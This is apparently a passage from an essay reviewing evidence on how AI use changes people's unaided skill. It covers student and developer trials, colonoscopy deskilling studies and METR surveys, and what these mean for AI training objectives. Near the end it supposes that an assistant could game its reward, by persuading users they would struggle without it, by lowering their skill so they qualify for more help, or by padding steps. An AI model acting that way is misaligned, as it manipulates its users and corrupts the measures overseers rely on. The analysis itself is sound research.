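In this trial, access to AI alone didn't significantly lower unaided scores. The difference between 0.62 and 0.65 is compatible with anything from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of about 5, a range that includes the 6-point fall Liu and colleagues found. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask explicitly for a full answer made a difference. Fewer than 40% of their AI-only group did so, whereas 61% of the AI group in the second fraction trial said they had used GPT-5 mainly for answers. Maier and colleagues also told participants in advance that the final test would measure what they could do alone, which may have encouraged them to practise.

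### Trials in which people did better afterwards

In other trials, people did better alone after using AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, brought 211 Middlebury College undergraduates into supervised computer rooms. Each had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Half could use ordinary ChatGPT, and the rest could use the web but no AI.

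On a test taken without any aids immediately afterwards, the control group got 56.3% of the questions right, and the group that had had access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher. About a week later, the AI group still led by 5.1 points on a new test. Graders who didn't know which group a student was in also rated the AI group's second essays, written without AI, higher for style and relevance. The improvement in overall quality was not significant.

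Only about two-thirds of the students who were allowed to use AI did so. If access alone made no difference to the students who didn't use it, the immediate gain for those who did was about 10 points. But students with access to AI were 12.6 points more likely to cheat on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for up to a third of the immediate gain. Students in the lowest quarter by grades or admission test scores gained very little.

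Several other trials point the same way:

- Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, although the two kinds of hint didn't differ significantly from each other.
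- *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor in Schools Can Improve Learning Outcomes* (2024) reports that high-school students learning English made greater gains in grammar when interactive sessions with GPT-4 replaced their usual homework. The trial covered only four classes.
- Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested more than 6,000 middle-school students a week after they practised mathematics on a learning platform. Adding an AI tutor produced marginally significant gains when students had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. The comparison was with the same platform without the AI.

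Contractor and Reyes also compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised trials. On average, learning rose by 0.18 standard deviations in those estimates, compared with an immediate gain of 0.27 in their own trial and a loss of 0.19 with GPT Base in the Turkish school. They observe that losses often occurred where the AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains where it acted as a coach. The positive average is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot that gives answers on request won't harm learning.

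Contractor and Reyes's own trial doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because the students had an unrestricted chatbot. The task may explain the difference. Someone who copies the answer to a fraction problem skips the whole exercise, whereas a student who asks ChatGPT to explain gene editing still has to read the explanation. The AI group spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. They also spent as long on the task as the control group, but they were in a room with little else to do and might have finished early at home. The researchers say their results don't imply that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

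These trials don't measure effects over months or years. Liu and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, and Maier and colleagues tested people in the same session. Contractor and Reyes waited about a week, as did Oreopoulos and colleagues. Huang and Vishnoi's model of skill and delegation makes predictions over a much longer period. Hospital records of doctors who perform endoscopies cover months of AI use, but those doctors weren't randomly assigned.

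### What the objectives would do with these results

The results from the Turkish school show how much a gain reward depends on when the designer measures q. During practice, with the AI, the reward is 0.137 for GPT Base and 0.361 for GPT Tutor, but in the exam it is −0.054 and −0.004, respectively. Timing also matters for the floor constraint, which GPT Base satisfies during practice and violates in the exam.

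A permission rule is sensitive to small shifts near its threshold. Suppose a designer allows help only when a person's success rate is below t = 0.75, and measures the rate again after each session. In the second fraction trial, a typical member of the AI group, at 0.71, would be allowed help, while a typical member of the control group, at 0.77, would not. About 15 minutes with the assistant would therefore be enough to make people eligible for more help.

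Taking the baseline from a control group would avoid this, because the assistant can't lower that baseline by weakening its own users. But the comparison would still give only averages. On a typical final problem in the second fraction trial, 77% of the control group and 71% of the AI group succeeded. If we take these figures as exact, earlier access to the AI caused between 6% and 29% of people to fail the problem and up to 23% to solve it.

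We also can't tell from a test score whose work the earlier task was. In the trial at Middlebury College, a language model that read the chat logs classified 32% of the AI users as having had ChatGPT do the work for them. A detector attributed more than half of the text in their first essays to AI. Yet on the test immediately afterwards, these students scored 0.33 standard deviations above the control group, compared with 0.44 for those who had used ChatGPT mainly to explain things. A gain reward based on that test would have been positive for both kinds of help.

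In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, two programmers had the assistant write their code and then asked it questions until they understood the code. They averaged 86% on the quiz, against 65% for the seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. Nine people are too few to show which method teaches more. But a reward based on quiz scores would have favoured the help given to the two, even though only the seven wrote their own programs.

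## Records of real use and people's own estimates

Most trials take AI away from people who have used it for minutes or hours. Many doctors and programmers have worked with it for months or years, and some still do part of their work without it. If records showed how well they do that part, a designer could estimate the unaided success rate from ordinary use, without an experiment.

### Colonoscopies in Poland

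The best-known attempt comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that flags possible adenomas on the screen. From then on, whether the doctor had the AI depended on the date of the examination. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with examinations done without AI in the three months after it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, gives their average experience as 28 years. The counts below come from The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*.

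| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points after the AI was introduced (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Whether the AI helped depends on which unaided rate is the baseline. Detection with AI was 2.9 points higher than the doctors' unaided rate in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than their rate before the AI arrived. Neither of these two differences is statistically significant. If they are real, a reward for gains over a re-measured baseline would favor the AI, even though the doctors found adenomas in a larger share of their patients before they had it.

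The records don't show whether the doctors missed anything dangerous. Zhou reports that the number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and that the doctors found cancer in six patients before the change and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

### Other explanations for the fall

The date determined which of the later patients had AI, but the main comparison is between two periods, and patients were not randomly assigned to those periods. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists time trends, changes in the mix of patients and the season as possible explanations for the difference between the periods.

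Women made up 62% of patients before the centres introduced the AI and 55% afterwards. Men are more likely to have adenomas, so this change alone should have raised the detection rate, yet it fell. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex, age and other differences, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%, compared with 27% in the raw counts. But they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded. Zhou points out that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects how much they find.

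In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the heavier workload may have left the doctors hurried or tired. He also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may just have changed their habits.

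What the fall means for the baseline depends on whether doctors lost skill or only shifted their attention. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal that published the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) write that doctors with a reliable AI may spend less attention on scanning each image and more on exposing the whole surface of the bowel. Without AI, they would then do worse until they changed back. A lost skill takes longer to recover. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

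Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to record performance with and without AI separately and to schedule regular practice with the AI switched off. Such practice would preserve the skill and keep the baseline measurable. In their reply to the letter, Budzyń and his co-authors call their own study hypothesis-generating and ask for proper trials.

### Norway, Japan and the United States

Later studies haven't confirmed the fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

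| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before. A lasting fall as large as the 31% in Poland is therefore unlikely for them, although a smaller one is possible. The evidence on the less experienced doctors is weaker, because three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase and the whole group gained experience during the study.

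Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the results from the two countries. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. A habit of waiting for the AI's signal might last while doctors still use the AI and fade after they stop. If so, "without the AI" has two meanings even for one doctor, because her success rate would be lower on an occasional day without AI than if the hospital removed the system for good.

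But the Japanese evidence doesn't fit this explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a hospital that installed AI in half its examination rooms and followed 4,712 matched patients from 2021 to 2023. The AI stayed in use throughout, as in Poland, yet detection in the rooms without it did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss.

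If exposure to AI does lower unaided performance, it also distorts trials that measure AI's benefit. Budzyń and his co-authors raise this possibility about earlier trials, whose control doctors may have been using AI elsewhere. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it, a gain of 8 points. If exposure to AI had lowered the control doctors' detection rate by 6 points, as in Poland, the gain over doctors who had never used AI would be only 2 points. Zhou warns that nobody can tell whether this happened without checking how each trial assigned its doctors.

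A study at American hospitals for military veterans largely avoids the problem, because whole facilities either received the AI or did not. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that the detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities with AI and slipped from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 without it. If the control doctors had no AI, a loss of skill from using it can't explain the 4.9-point difference between these changes. The study didn't test how doctors at the AI facilities would do without it. That comparison will now be harder to make, because the Department of Veterans Affairs found the results convincing enough to buy the AI for all its facilities and no longer has a group of doctors who work without it.

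### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Software development lost its comparison group more gradually, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, documented how it happened. In early 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues ran a randomised trial for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, AI couldn't make them look more productive just by producing more code.

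The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Experts had also predicted a time saving, with economists expecting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

Suppose a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI and took 119 with it. A developer who knows it took 119 minutes but believes AI saved 20% must think it would have taken her about 149 minutes alone (119/0.8), which overestimates the baseline by about half. Alternatively, she may be right about the 100 minutes but remember the 119 as 80. The trial doesn't show which mistake the developers made.

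Two later papers suggest that people know fairly well how long they would take alone. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), people's predictions for working alone were accurate on average, but with AI they took almost a minute longer than predicted. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports the same pattern for simple tasks. People expected to take 99 seconds alone and 43 with AI, but took 94 and 86. The actual difference of about 8 seconds could have been due to chance.

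Their estimates of effort showed the opposite pattern, as they correctly predicted how much effort a task would take with AI but overestimated the effort of doing it alone (2.66 on the paper's scale, against an actual 2.36). So someone can correctly estimate how long a task would take her alone and still overestimate how hard it would be. This error is more worrying for authorship because it could lead her to hand over work she could have managed comfortably. However, these tasks took a minute or two, and people made their predictions beforehand. The developers were looking back on tasks that took two hours on average, which makes the alternative harder to imagine.

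The slowdown can't tell us how today's tools affect speed, because the developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old. Becker and colleagues said at the time that their result might not hold for later models. The gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times is the more lasting finding, although its size may have changed too.

### How the AI-free tasks disappeared

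METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They submitted more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) announced that the results were no longer a reliable measure of how much AI helped.

Developers had to do half of the tasks without AI, and some declined to join because they didn't want to work that way. Of those who joined, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Another admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

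That developer's figures show how much holding back tasks can distort a trial's result. Suppose someone has ten tasks. Eight take 10 hours each alone and 9 with AI, and the other two take 20 hours each alone and 2 with AI. All ten together take 120 hours alone and 76 with AI, a saving of 37%. If the developer holds back the last two, the remaining eight take 80 hours alone and 72 with AI, and the saving appears to be only 10%. Assigning those eight at random can't correct this, because the tasks where AI helps most aren't in the trial.

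Other changes made the results harder to interpret. METR had reduced the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some of the people who cared most about working with AI from taking part. Developers who used AI agents often did something else while the agent worked, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. Some also said that the quality of the finished work depended on whether they used AI.

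The raw results may be unreliable, but they favour AI. Returning developers took 18% less time with it and new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals include a 9% slowdown. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. A later analysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this. It estimates a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers withheld such tasks, including them would have raised the average speed-up.

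METR considered several new designs, each with a drawback. It could pay people more for a shorter, more intensive experiment, or give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would no longer be the developers' own work. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would prevent developers from holding back particular tasks, but more of them would refuse to take part. As the tasks people do with AI become larger, paying someone to do the same tasks without it also becomes more expensive.

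A popular AI assistant can remove the evidence for its own baseline, the rate at which its users would succeed without it, even if no one's skill declines. People who still choose to work without AI can't simply replace the missing comparison group. They may distrust AI, or do work that it handles badly, so their success rate may differ from what AI users would achieve alone.

### Asking people what they would have done

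METR next ran a survey, which does not require anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, how AI had changed their work. The median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of the effect on value were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded.

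Speed and value differ partly because AI changes what people choose to do. In one of METR's examples, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive display of some data, which would have taken much longer by hand but isn't very important to the project. Without AI, the researcher would probably not have built it. If the baseline is the time the same display would have taken by hand, AI has saved many hours. If the baseline is what the researcher would otherwise have done that week, AI has saved none of those hours, and the gain is only what the display is worth.

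To estimate the value, METR asked people to imagine the counterfactual in different ways. It asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The first and third answers should match, since someone who would need two months would produce half as much in one, but METR found a clear discrepancy between them.

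METR is sceptical of the size of the reported gains. Its own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group it examined. It also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It was confident that the two whose work had public results had overstated the increase. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so those who did may be unusually interested in AI.

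Survey respondents also compared past and present, estimating that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. Becker and colleagues measured a slowdown in roughly the same period as the 2025 estimate, but they studied different people and measured a different quantity.

The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR regards this as weak evidence and proposes that a future survey take AI away from some respondents for a month, so that their answers have consequences. This would also let researchers compare a month of unaided work with people's predictions.

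### Steps that a language model imagines

If people can't or won't work without AI, a program could try to work out what they would have done. *Offloading Score* presents such a method for computer tasks. Software records a person's keystrokes, clicks and screen images, and a language model groups them into steps, such as writing a function or testing a button. A language model then identifies each step that used AI and replaces it with the steps an average user would have taken to reach the same point without AI. If the person took n steps and the imagined version has m, then

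offloading score = (m − n)/m

Suppose a programmer builds a timer that reminds people to take breaks, one of the tasks in the paper's experiment. She takes ten steps, and an AI tool writes code for her in three of them. The language model replaces these three with 15 steps, including looking up how a browser keeps time and writing the countdown by hand. Then n is 10, m is 7 + 15 = 22, and her score is (22 − 10)/22, or 0.55, which means AI saved her a little over half of the steps.

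To validate the score, the researchers recruited 40 freelance developers and gave half one hour for a task and the other half four hours. People under time pressure tend to rely more on tools, so a good measure should give the one-hour group a higher score. That group averaged 0.451, compared with 0.308 for the four-hour group (p = 0.018). The share of the code that came from AI differed less clearly between the groups (p = 0.072), and the developers' own ratings of mental demand hardly differed.

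This result supports the score as a measure of how much people rely on AI, but doesn't establish that the imagined steps are right. The experiment had no group without AI, and it excluded participants who didn't use AI. In the most direct check, 20 of the developers each saw five of the replacements for their own AI-assisted steps and rated whether each was a reasonable way to reach the same goal. They gave more than 60% of the replacements a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and 15% a 1 or 2. But a developer can agree that a step is reasonable without thinking that she would have taken it.

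The researchers chose the average user because it lets them apply the same method to everyone, and because they thought a short recording would give too noisy a picture of any one person's habits. But this choice can change the result considerably. If the programmer in the example is an expert who would have needed only six steps instead of 15, m is 13 and her score is 3/13, or 0.23. The standard method would still give her 0.55. For a beginner who would have needed 40 steps, m is 47 and the score should be 0.79. The researchers acknowledge that people's skills vary a lot and leave personal versions for later work.

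The formula also assumes that the person would have finished the task without AI. In effect, it sets the unaided success rate p to 1 and measures only how much work the person would have needed, so an authorship penalty based on that p would always be zero. But of the eleven developers who had fairly high scores and could still answer questions well about how their programs worked, five said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build. Without it, they might have learned how, left the feature out or given up.

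The paper suggests that designers could use the score as a signal to train AI agents to avoid excessive reliance. An agent trained this way might lower the score in unhelpful ways. For example, if the programmer's tool made her click through ten pointless confirmations, and the language model counted these as her own steps, n and m would both rise by ten. Her score would fall from 0.55 to 12/32, or 0.38, although she had done no more of the real work.

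### Where the methods disagree

These methods describe different worlds without AI, which explains some of their disagreements.

| Evidence | What "without AI" refers to | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial in late 2025 | tasks that developers were willing to do without AI | 4% to 18% less time with AI |
| METR's survey in 2026 | what people believe they would have done | three times as fast with AI |
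| Polish hospital records | doctors who use AI for other patients | unaided detection down 6 points |
| Norwegian trial | doctors who have stopped using AI | no significant change in unaided detection |
| *Offloading Score* | an average user who always finishes | 31% to 45% of steps saved by AI |

The sharpest conflict is between METR's trial and its survey. The survey's figure of working three times as fast means taking 67% less time, far more than the trial found. Some of the difference may be real, because the survey covers later tools and other kinds of work. The trial also lost the tasks where AI helps most, which lowers its estimate, while people in surveys tend to exaggerate how much AI helps. The true saving for people like these therefore probably lies between the two, which leaves a wide range for anyone who wants to put a number into an objective.

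Self-reports are also a risky basis for a reward. In early 2025, a gain reward would have been positive if based on the developers' estimates but negative if based on recorded times. An assistant trained on the estimates could increase its reward by making people feel productive, or by persuading them that they would have struggled without it.

Hospital records and repeated trials can detect an assistant's effect on what people can do alone, provided that people still do some work without AI. The Offloading Score misses this effect because it compares everyone with the same average user. If the programmer gradually forgot how to write a countdown, the language model would still replace her AI-assisted steps with the same 15 steps, and her score would remain 0.55.
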